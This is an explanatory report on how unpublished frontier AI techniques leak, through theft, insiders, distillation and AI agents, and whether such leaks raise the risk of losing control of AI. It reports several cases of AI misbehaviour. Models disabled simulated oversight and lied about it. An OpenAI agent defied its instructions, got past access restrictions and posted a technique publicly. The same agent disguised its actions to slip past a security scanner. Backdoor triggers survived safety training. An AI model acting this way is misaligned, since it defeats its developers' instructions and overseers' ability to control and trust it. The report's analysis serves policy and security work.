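# Leakage of frontier AI algorithms and the risk of losing control of AI

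## What an algorithmic insight is and how its leakage could do harm indirectly

Modern AI systems are built from three inputs: computing power, data and algorithms. Frontier developers, the companies and state projects whose models are among the most capable, publish some of their algorithms and keep others secret. The secret ones matter because they let a developer build a stronger system with the same chips. Such a technique can reach outsiders through a published paper, a careless conversation or a theft. The leak itself injures nobody, but over the following months or years other developers may advance faster, developers may have less time or will to make powerful systems safe, and people may end up with an AI system that they cannot correct or stop.

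### Algorithmic insights

The most detailed definition comes from RAND, an American non-profit research organization. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines an algorithmic insight as a new technique, method or piece of design know-how that makes AI systems materially better, whether cheaper to train, more capable or easier to deploy. The definition covers both the idea and the code that implements it, but excludes chips, data and finished models. It also excludes common knowledge such as backpropagation (the standard procedure for correcting a neural network by tracing its errors backwards), unless a company has built that knowledge into its own implementation.

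RAND sorts insights by the stage of a model's life at which they apply. The transformer, a training insight, is a network design in which a model relates all the words of a passage to one another at once instead of reading them in sequence, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. Post-training insights apply after the main training run. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and further training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Inference insights make a trained model faster, cheaper or better in use. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts the next few words and a large model checks them, which is quicker than having the large model write every word. All of these examples are now public, and outsiders can only guess at the current secrets.

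Insights range in length from a sentence or two to tens of thousands of lines of code. The core idea of the transformer was short enough that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, spoke in 2025 of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", according to a TechCrunch report relayed in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets*. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend.

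### How insights differ from model weights

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a finished AI model. Someone who steals them can run the model, adapt it and profit from it without doing any research. Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, that the thief can also remove the safety training the developer added before release.

A stolen insight helps its new owner build models, including each later generation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of an adversary who obtained the core techniques of RLHF before they were published. The adversary would not have gained a working model, but every large language model it trained from then on would have been easier to use and would have followed its makers' intentions better. To train those models, the adversary would need chips, data and skilled engineers. Someone without them might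 still sell the technique to a better-equipped buyer, or use it to close one particular gap.

Model weights and algorithmic secrets also differ in when their theft starts to matter. In the *lock down the labs* section of Situational Awareness (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner conceded that the theft of GPT-4's weights would hardly matter, because the weights worth guarding were those of far stronger models still some years away. But he argued that the labs were already developing the algorithmic secrets behind those models. AI 2027's *Security Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of very rapid AI progress, accordingly rates the protection of weights and secrets on separate scales.

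In practice the boundary is blurred. Someone who has a model's weights may be able to infer some of the techniques used to produce them. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. This can happen without anyone copying a weight file or reading a design document.

### Effective compute

Researchers usually express the value of an insight through effective compute:

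effective compute = computing power × algorithmic efficiency

Computing power here means the number of calculations that go into training a model. Efficiency is always relative to some reference algorithm. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, count one algorithm as twice as good as another if it reaches the same benchmark result with half the compute. (The concept is older: Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) applied it to image recognition.)

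For example, in 2022 researchers found a better rule for dividing a training budget between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. Ho and colleagues calculate that the rule cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of two to four at the scale of the frontier models of the time. A developer with 100 units of computing power who adopted it would have had 200 to 400 units of effective compute without buying more chips.

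Effective compute is a useful but coarse measure. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, lists among its limitations that effective compute does not separate lowering the cost of existing capabilities from extending the frontier, though algorithmic progress may do the first faster. The gains from algorithmic progress can also depend on scale. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), most of the innovations tested gave small gains that were the same at every scale. Together these came to less than a tenfold saving, roughly a tenth of the total improvement at 2023 levels of compute. Much of the rest depends on how much compute a developer has, so a small recipient would not necessarily get the same multiplier as a large developer.

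### Leakage, lead time and loss of control

Leakage occurs when an unpublished insight reaches people outside its developer, by any route. It counts as disclosure if the developer intends it and as theft if the recipient breaks the law to get the insight. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the word more narrowly, alongside theft and unauthorized replication, because they study only losses of confidentiality. Independent discovery by a rival is not leakage, but it also ends the originator's advantage. An insight's shelf life is the time until a rival discovers it independently or something better replaces it, for which RAND gives a range of weeks to years.

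Lead time is how many months one developer is ahead of its nearest rival. If a developer is nine months ahead and a leaked technique saves the rival four months, the lead time falls to five. Lead time matters for safety because a developer that is months ahead can hold back a model for further testing and still release it first. The developer could spend those months on safety research, which makes AI systems less likely to cause harm, or on capability research, which makes them more capable. Some research, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), does both.

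Loss of control is harder to define. A working definition is a situation in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and focuses on systems that actively undermine oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes cases in which people passively hand over control. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares existing definitions and finds that they differ on how severe the outcome must be and whether recovery is possible. It proposes a spectrum from deviations that people can contain fairly easily to human extinction.

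Experts disagree about how likely a loss of control is. Some regard extinction as plausible. Others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Laboratory evidence is limited. In experiments, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it. The Singapore Consensus, from August 2026, treats such findings as evidence about component abilities, not as evidence that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

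### From a leak to a loss of control

The argument that leakage endangers human control has five links:

1. An unpublished insight gets out.
2. Someone outside the developer can use it.
3. AI capabilities arrive sooner, or in more places.
4. Developers do less safety work for each step in capability, or less careful developers take the step.
5. Loss of control becomes likelier.

The argument depends on all five links, and each can fail. If, purely for illustration, each link had an 80% chance of holding given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain would hold about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

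A leak causes no indirect harm if the recipient has already found the technique or has a better one. A recipient may also learn something valuable but lack the chips, data or engineers to use it. Some efficiency gains grow with scale, so a recipient with little computing power would benefit little from them.

Even a recipient who can use the insight may not change what AI systems can do in the world, since the savings might go into running existing models more cheaply. A leak can make capabilities arrive sooner or in more places, and each effect needs its own evidence. Capabilities arrive sooner if the leak helps somebody surpass the best existing systems, and in more places if it helps a laggard or a small team reach a level that others reached before. The second effect seems easier to bring about with post-training and inference insights, since, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note,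 these are often cheap enough for small groups to apply to publicly available models.

The claim that faster AI progress leads to less safety work rests on an argument about competition. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race in which every party prizes coming first would leave less time to work out how to align AI with human intentions, and would pull resources away from safety research. The International AI Safety Report says more cautiously that companies may face a trade-off between releasing quickly and reducing risk. In the experiment behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who lagged behind their opponent were more likely to choose the unsafe option. The experiment was a game, and a leak could strengthen or weaken this tendency, depending on whether it puts one player further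 ahead or helps another catch up. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that competition does not always reduce safety, so the effect needs to be shown in each setting.

Less safety work per step would, finally, have to translate into a greater chance of losing control. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, writes this relation down. At any moment the danger of catastrophe, which includes loss of control, is

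hazard = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

where h is the danger of having models of a given capability in use, k × speed is the danger of training stronger ones whose properties nobody yet knows, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. In Gan's illustrative calibration, a year of safety research multiplies the hazard at every later capability level by about 0.36. The same figures imply that a developer who reaches a given level six months sooner, at the same speed of advance, faces a hazard there about two-thirds higher, because half a year of learning is missing.

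But the model can also give the opposite result. Slower development means more knowledge at each level, but also more months spent there. If all the danger came from having models in use, and it were the same at every level, going slower would only prolong the exposure. (Gan assumes that the danger ends once AI surpasses human scientists in every field, which is open to doubt.) The numbers describe a hypothetical scenario and are not estimates for real laboratories. The formula does show that whether faster development is more dangerous depends on how much safety researchers learn per month, and on whether the danger lies in building new systems or in running existing ones.

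The International AI Safety Report gives another reason to doubt this last step. Loss of control would require AI systems with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. A leaked insight most directly affects capabilities. Whether the resulting system has harmful propensities, and whether anyone connects it to a power grid or a bank, depends on the recipient's later decisions.

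### Direct misuse, and the disagreement over spread

In this chain, the leak of a more efficient training method does harm only through the later choices of people who may all mean well, and any harm would be hard to trace back to the leak. Publishing a recipe for a weapon is dangerous in a more direct way, because a reader with bad intentions and some materials can do harm by following it. Some insights pose both dangers. RAND cites the worry that certain techniques could help non-experts develop dangerous capabilities, which is a path to misuse that does not require anyone to lose control of an AI system.

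Most insights are more general than that, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not assume that leaking them is bad on balance. When a general improvement spreads, its originator usually loses money, but whether society gains or loses is, in their words, "highly contested". A technique that improves medical reasoning does good wherever it spreads, while one that makes all models more efficient will help both hospitals and reckless developers. The researchers leave it to policymakers and developers to decide which insights to share, and expect that the right answer may change as AI systems acquire new beneficial or dangerous abilities.

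## How insights leave a laboratory

An insight can leave its developer when somebody publishes it, mentions it in conversation, takes it to a new job or steals it. A released model also reveals a little about how it was built, and in 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had posted a technique on the public internet. These routes differ in how much they convey. An overheard remark may convey an idea but not ten thousand lines of code, and a thief can copy the code without gaining the experience needed to make it work.

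### What worried RAND's experts

The RAND study of algorithmic insights lists 44 attack vectors, or ways of obtaining an insight without permission, in nine categories that range from stolen passwords to armed break-ins. Thirty-eight come from RAND's earlier study of model weights. The six new ones are former employees, conversations designed to draw out secrets, three forms of surveillance, and tampering with training data so that a model later covertly leaks information. To compile the list, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 with 20 experts, half of whom took part remotely and in their own time. The participants filled in worksheets on which attacks were feasible and which defences worked, and the researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each.

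The experts judged each vector against five classes of attacker. The weakest is a single person with some security skills, a few days and at most $1,000. The strongest is a state operation with about 1,000 specialists, several years and up to $1 billion. Several vectors seemed feasible even for the weakest class: exposed passwords, badly configured systems, deceived employees, former staff, and tampered software from outside suppliers. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, these succeed mainly because the defender makes mistakes, so the attacker needs little technical skill.

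The participants worried most about human sources. They repeatedly mentioned employees giving something away in casual conversation, at a conference or in a social setting, where technical controls help little. Three of the 20 specialized in human-intelligence attacks and only one in AI research, so the panel was probably better at judging how spies get people to talk than how much a competitor could build from what they said. The ratings are also opinions about what attackers could do rather than counts of what they have done, which would be hard to get because companies have reasons to keep quiet about their losses.

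### Publication, job changes and conversation

RAND's catalogue covers only unauthorized acquisition, so it omits publication, which can transfer an idea very fully. A paper on a training method usually explains the reasoning and gives the equations and test results, and if the researchers release their code, readers do not have to write their own. The transformer and RLHF both reached the rest of the field through papers. But even a good paper leaves things out, often including failed experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues included the importance of knowing what does not work when they sorted their experts' comments about insights.

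A company may also disclose more than it intended. Drafts of conference talks, paper submissions and grant applications can describe a technique, and they are often stored with weaker protection than the main code repository.

Staff who change employer take their knowledge of what failed with them. An engineer who has spent two years on large training runs knows which settings made a run collapse and which promising ideas took a month and led nowhere. At a new company, that person can rebuild a method from memory and repair it when it goes wrong, which no document can do. But nobody remembers the tens of thousands of lines in a large codebase, so departing staff transfer ideas and practical judgement more completely than insights that consist mostly of engineering.

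Much of this movement is lawful, and the boundary between a person's general skill and a former employer's secret is hard to draw. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that former employees may not realize that what they know is proprietary. The earlier study of model weights had no equivalent category, because a person cannot memorize billions of numbers.

Conversation transfers less material than any other route, but the workshop discussed ideas that a researcher could pass on in a 30-minute call. Intelligence services use the term "elicitation" for steering a friendly technical chat so that the other person discloses something without noticing its importance. AI researchers are easy targets for this because their field values open discussion and they may not know which details their employer regards as secret. The listener learns that a method works and roughly how, but still has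 to run the experiments. A conversation could convey most of what matters about an idea as compact as the transformer, but little more than a hint about a long training pipeline.

Job changes and careless remarks seldom produce a court file or a press release. The documented cases therefore overrepresent theft.

### Insider theft: the Google case

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. During that time he was discussing a job as chief technology officer with one Chinese start-up and founding another, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

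The files described the systems Google uses to train and run large models: its custom chips, its network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. Only part of this is algorithmic insight in RAND's sense, which excludes chips, and the coordinating software comes closest. The trade secrets in the case concerned how to run very large training jobs, not the recipes for Google's models.

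An insider can take such bulky material whole, as Ding did, but how useful it was to his company is less certain. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes the indictment's excerpt from a November 2023 Zhisuan document, which said of Google's computing platform that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". The company did develop a software platform to help train AI models, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, but that does not show that it used Google's files to do so. Ding's lawyer told the jury that his client had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026).

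The courts have so far treated the case as theft from Google, not espionage for China. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). In September Ding was sentenced to 12 months less a day in prison and two years of supervised release, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The Justice Department is appealing against the August ruling.

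On 19 October 2026 the US State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three related firms. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) quotes the department as finding that Zhisuan "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" the theft of trade secrets. A company could fit that description without having benefitted, so the finding does not establish that Zhisuan gained technically. China's commerce ministry denied that the country's progress in AI had anything to do with stolen secrets, and MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan.

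In the August ruling, Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, but at the sentencing he spoke of a "systematic, brazen effort". Either way, one employee kept copying files for most of a year, which fits the experts' view that insiders are hard to stop. The case is much weaker evidence that competitors turn stolen documents into AI systems.

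### Intrusion and suppliers

Intruders obtain different information depending on which systems they reach. Early in 2023, a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technologies from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not get into the systems where the company houses and builds its AI, according to *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times report carried by The Star. The hacker therefore obtained discussions of methods but not the code. Such discussions are fragmentary, but they can include engineers' reasons for choosing one design over another, which code often lacks.

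OpenAI's executives told their staff about the breach but not the public or the FBI. According to SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI*, the company reasoned that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and appeared to be a private individual with no known link to a foreign government. The public learned of the breach from the newspaper more than a year later. Nobody has publicly shown that a competitor received the material or built anything with it.

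Some exposures are accidental. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) reports that in July 2025 a staff member of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models of the AI company xAI. Such access lets an outsider use a model and study its answers, but doesn't include the design documents or the training code. To gain any insight, the outsider would have to infer it from the model's answers or distill the model.

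Suppliers can also expose a developer's work. AI companies rent computing services, give information to contractors and build on software that outsiders maintain. A contractor can leak only what it has had access to. For instance, a firm that writes practice problems for a model would see what the developer wants to teach the model, and perhaps how the developer grades the answers, but not the training algorithm. A software component that has been tampered with can expose far more, because it runs inside the developer's systems and may be able to read the complete code.

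The RAND experts rated attacks through software suppliers as highly feasible for every class of attacker, because most AI development relies on open-source components that anyone can try to corrupt. They thought hardware was much harder to compromise, since doing so takes physical access, a relationship with a manufacturer or a long-running operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also count investors and grant-givers among the risks, because funding that looks innocent at first can later give the funder a way to force access.

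### What a released model gives away

When a company puts a model on the market, anyone can examine its behaviour. Benchmark results, answers and response times can give clues to the model's architecture, the way its parts are arranged. Some insights are much easier to infer than others. The general idea of a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, was obvious to anybody who used one, but a small improvement to the training procedure may leave no recognizable trace in the finished product.

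Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite researchers who recovered the embedding matrices of some OpenAI models through ordinary paid access. An embedding matrix is only one component of a model, a table of numbers that converts between words and the quantities the model calculates with. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also cite a 2025 survey on reconstructing architecture details and parameters from a model's answers. The experts in RAND's earlier study disagreed widely about how plausible a threat such extraction is.

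Inference tends to reveal only the outline of an insight. A competitor who sees that a new kind of model works knows the approach is worth funding, but still has to find a working method, which may differ from the original.

### Distillation

Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, transfers abilities in the areas the questions covered. The answers do not include the original developer's training data, learning algorithm, method of rewarding good answers or failed experiments.

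Suppose a company invents a new way of rewarding a model for correct mathematical proofs. A rival that collects a million of the resulting proofs can train its own model to write similar ones, but it still does not know the method. If the company then applies the method to chemistry, the rival has to collect chemistry answers too. If the rival had stolen the method instead, it could have trained models for both subjects, and for others the company had not tried, provided it had the chips and engineers.

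A model's answers sometimes contain clues to how its developer trained it, especially when the model writes out its intermediate reasoning. This is one reason for developers to hide that reasoning. Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, can also be enough for a company that wants a competitive product and does not care how the original was trained.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of the company's terms of service and regional restrictions. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the US House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and had systematically harvested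 its models' answers.

These are accusations by companies against their competitors. Anthropic acknowledges that developers routinely distil their own models into smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is about permission and scale, and Fortune (2026) reported the allegations and considered where standard industry practice begins.

Anthropic's figures give the number of exchanges, not how much the recipients' models improved. Just Security concludes that China's apparent gains in efficiency did not come from engineering alone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's strong results at least partly to algorithmic innovation, in which they include distillation from reasoning models. The recipients plausibly benefited, since distillation is a proven technique, but how much remains unsettled. Even a large benefit would mostly show that abilities had spread, and would not show that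 Anthropic's or OpenAI's unpublished methods had.

### AI agents that handle internal code

AI developers increasingly let AI systems read and write their code. An agent with access to a repository can copy the full implementation of a technique and write a clear explanation of it, so insights may leak more completely this way than by most other routes.

A company's own coding assistant can leak its secrets. If the assistant has access to every project, its suggestions can reveal parts of a secret technique to an employee who is allowed to see only one project, or to an outsider who has taken over that employee's account. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2025 demonstration in which researchers used a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat to extract source code from private repositories. They also heard from security staff at frontier developers who worry that an adversary could tamper with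 training data so that a model behaves normally until a certain phrase or date appears, then copies secrets to a less protected place. Anthropic has shown in experiments that such hidden triggers can survive standard safety training, though the models in those experiments were triggered to write insecure code, not to leak secrets.

The clearest documented leak by an agent involved no adversary. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model built to work on its own for long periods. OpenAI tested it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model developed a technique called PowerCool, which led to a significant improvement. PowerCool sets the learning rate, which determines how far each training step changes a model's numbers. Developers commonly lower this rate towards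 the end of training, and PowerCool lowers it along a power-law curve.

OpenAI had instructed the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which were to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent about an hour getting past the restrictions that should have blocked outside access, then submitted PowerCool to the contest's public repository as pull request 287, a proposal to change the shared code. OpenAI does not mention the model posting any model weights or code from the company's training systems.

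The company quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six successive record-setting entries, one of them produced by another AI system, cite it, and together they cut the record from 3,030 training steps to 2,890. When the company Prime Intellect tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on the contest, the model found the submission, built PowerCool into its own solution and credited the source.

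Here, unlike in the Google case or the 2023 breach, the recipients demonstrably used what had leaked. They also received nearly all of the technique, because it was compact and arrived in a form that others could adopt at once. The stakes were low, however, because the model had invented PowerCool for a public contest on a small language model. The records do not show whether the technique would help in training a frontier system, or how much it contributed to the later entries, which may have combined it with other ideas.

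None of RAND's 44 vectors quite fits this event, although the researchers had a label for leaks by misaligned AI systems when they analysed the workshop discussions. The model had two conflicting instructions and followed the wrong one. OpenAI suspended internal access to the model after this and other incidents, then restored limited access once it had added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions.

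In another incident, the model noticed while working on a problem that other systems had submitted successful private solutions, and it tried to recover them from the computers running the evaluation. When a security scanner blocked its first attempt, it disguised what it was doing to get past the scanner. Such an agent could bring a competitor's secrets into a company that had never asked for them, rather than leak the company's own.

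## What a leaked insight is worth to the recipient

The speedrun entries that cited PowerCool cut the record by less than 5%. Researchers can seldom measure the effect of a leak even that directly. Frontier developers keep their best techniques secret, so researchers estimate the value of these techniques by starting from the rate at which AI algorithms improve each year. The value of a leak then depends on how much of that improvement only the developer has, and how much of it the recipient could use.

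### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress as the yearly rise in efficiency. If reaching a given test score took 300 units of computing power one year and 100 the next, algorithmic efficiency tripled. New models with better algorithms tend to also have more computing power and better data, so researchers have to separate these effects statistically.

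The standard historical estimate comes from the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. For each model they knew how well it predicted the next word in standard collections of text. They started from a known regularity:

prediction error = A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the size of the model, D is the amount of text it learned from, and the other letters are constants. They then let N and D count for more with every passing year, as if later models were larger and had read more than they really had, and looked for the growth rates that best fitted the data. The computing power needed for a given result halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months means an improvement of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8×, per year, which most writers round to 3×. The figure covers only pre-training, the main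 training run, and so leaves out RLHF and everything else that developers do afterwards.

Word prediction is a narrow test, and most harder tests become too easy within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by placing 179 models and 38 tests on one scale of capability. They then split each model's capability into two parts:

capability = k × ln(computing power) + b

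Here k measures how much capability rises with computing power, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, the researchers needed models that differed in size but shared a training recipe. They had enough data for only three families, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The computing power needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), about 6, each year.

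That estimate depends heavily on twelve models. With the k from Llama 2 alone it is 4×, and with the k from Llama 3.1 it is 20×, because a smaller k attributes less of the progress to computing power and more to algorithms. Across the three families, the range is 1× to 50×. Tracking the models with the best algorithms at each date, instead of the most capable models, gave about 9×.

A simpler method is to pick a level of performance, find the least computing power any model had needed to reach it by each date, and draw a line through the points. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, calls this "lines on a graph" in its essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, applied the method to models from 2023 to 2025. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60×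 per Year* (2025) reports that the computing power needed fell 16× a year at the median performance level, and about 60× a year if the levels are averaged using the author's own weights.

The slopes of the individual lines in the full MIRI post range from 2× to about 30,000× a year, and some lines are based on only two models. One line begins with xAI's Grok 3, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same capability level with far less computing power. That gap reflects a difference in efficiency between the two companies rather than a week of algorithmic progress. When a critic objected that a couple of inefficient models produced the result, the author removed them and still got 16× and 44×. The critic accepted this but thought the method would still overstate progress, partly because developers tune later models more closely to the tests.

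| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in computing power for the same performance |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023, pre-training only | about 3× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | models up to 2025, mostly pre-training | about 6× (1–50×) |
| MIRI | 2023–2025, cheapest model at each level | 16–60× |
| Epoch AI | the essay author's best guess for all training | about 10× (2–50×) |

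MIRI's author estimates 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×, after weighing this analysis against earlier work. The Epoch essayist guesses 10× but warns that the guess might change from day to day for trivial reasons.

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the gap comes from what the studies count. The 3× figure covers progress only through 2023 and excludes post-training, where developers have since made large gains. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models improved on some science and mathematics tests by about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have allowed. Applying the 3× figure to later years would miss these gains.

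The MIRI figure is also a measure of catch-up, meaning how fast the compute needed to reach a given level falls for everyone else once somebody has reached it. Unlike the leader, followers know that the goal is reachable and can train on the outputs of the model that got there first. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model from the early days of distillation, which kept 97% of the abilities of its larger teacher at about 3% of the training compute. The leader cannot use this method to go beyond its own best model. A catch-up rate of 60× a year therefore doesn't mean that the leader's unpublished insights are worth that much.

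Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of what is called algorithmic progress came from better training data, with some recent exceptions such as reinforcement learning. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared changes in model design since GPT-2 with changes in public text collections over the same years. They say a naive reading of their result would attribute most of the progress from 2019 to 2024 to data engineering. This matters for leaks because an insight in RAND's sense includes a method for filtering web pages but not the resulting dataset. The method could leak in a conversation, but a recipient who also wanted the filtered text would have to copy it or repeat the work.

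The choice of test also affects how important algorithms appear. If the target is easy, they look unimportant because older methods could reach it with a little more computing power, as Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains. If the target is hard, older methods might have needed almost unlimited computing power, so algorithms appear to account for nearly all the progress.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists the historical estimate of 3× alongside Dario Amodei's guess of about 4× and an estimate of 3× derived from falling prices. The historical estimate concerns the cost of training models and the price estimate concerns the cost of running them, so the two 3× figures do not confirm each other.

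The 2024 study assumed that at any given date all developers had equally good algorithms, in which case none of them would have secrets worth stealing. Parker Whitfill, another researcher, argued that this assumption could make the study's estimate far too high or far too low. The Epoch essayist, who worked on the study, calls this objection potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

### How much of the progress is secret

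Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated the differences between developers directly. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. Then they fitted this equation:

ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

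The left-hand side converts a percentage into a number with no upper or lower limit, which a straight line fits better. The period effect captures improvements that all developers shared. The developer effect is the "secret sauce", whatever makes one company's models consistently better than another's for the same computing power. The remainder is specific to each model.

Ten times more computing power raises the left-hand side by 0.79, so an effect of size d equals multiplying computing power by 10^(d/0.79). The period effect between the first and last parts of the sample was 0.69, so the shared gain was about 7.5×. Spread evenly over the roughly 20 months between the midpoints of those periods, this would be about 3.5× a year, close to the historical estimate. However, the regression places all of the gain before the last period.

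Developers differed by much more than that. Some were up to 61 times as efficient as the reference group of small developers, with Microsoft and Nvidia at about 60 times and DeepSeek at 2.3 times. These multiples include the effects of good datasets, large models used as teachers, and skilled engineering, so a thief who copied a company's documents would get only part of the advantage. Mertens and colleagues also found that, after allowing for computing power and release date, a single developer's models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Either the companies built these models for different purposes, or even the owner of a good technique does not always get its full benefit.

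The results are weakest for the companies whose secrets matter most here. The estimate for OpenAI implies an advantage of about 10×, but the margin of error is wide enough that the true figure could be zero, as it could for Anthropic and xAI. These companies do not publish their training compute, so the researchers relied on outside guesses. Leaving those models out did not change the overall pattern. The study also excludes reasoning models, which had taken over the frontier by 2026. Adding the ten with available data made computing power somewhat less dominant.

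At the frontier, computing power explained 80–90% of performance. Between Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best models of the first and last periods, training compute grew almost 5,000-fold, enough on its own to produce more than the whole improvement in the score. Developer-specific techniques contributed about a tenth as much as computing power did, but they contributed far more at lower performance levels. The computing power that major developers needed to reach a modest score of 15% fell 50-fold, and these secret techniques accounted for about as much of that fall as shared progress. On this evidence, a leak would do more to help someone reach an existing level with less computing power than to help them surpass the best models.

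### How many months a leak could save

A multiple of effective compute is hard to picture, but it can be turned into time. Suppose that algorithms improve 3× a year and that a leading developer's computing power grows 5× a year. (The growth of computing power is an assumption for this example.) The leader's effective compute then grows 15× a year. Now suppose that a rival obtains everything the leader learned about algorithms in one year, had found none of it independently, and can use all of it. The rival's effective compute triples. At the leader's pace, tripling takes

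ln 3 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 0.41 years, or about 4.9 months.

Under these assumptions, a full year of the leader's insights is worth about five months of its overall progress. If algorithms improve 6× a year instead, the value is ln 6 ÷ ln 30 of a year, or about 6.3 months. If they improve 3× and computing power grows 4.1× a year, the rate that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites for notable models, the value is about 5.3 months. It stays below twelve months because part of the leader's progress comes from buying chips, which a leak does not transfer.

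The same arithmetic works for single techniques. The better rule for dividing a training budget, which cut the computing power needed by a factor of two to four, would have been worth three to six months at a pace of 15× a year. Reasoning training, if it really was a 10× gain, would have been worth about ten months, or most of an average year's progress. Most insights are much smaller. A technique that saves 10% of the computing power would be worth about two weeks.

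These figures measure time at the leader's pace, and a slower recipient would take longer to make the same progress alone. A developer that cannot buy more chips would need a year to triple its effective compute if its own algorithms improved 3× a year, and about two years if they improved 1.7× a year. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that theft or leakage "could compress years of AI progress for adversaries". That is plausible for a recipient far behind the frontier, or for a leak covering several years of work, but a close rival with plenty of chips would more likely save months.

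### Too few chips

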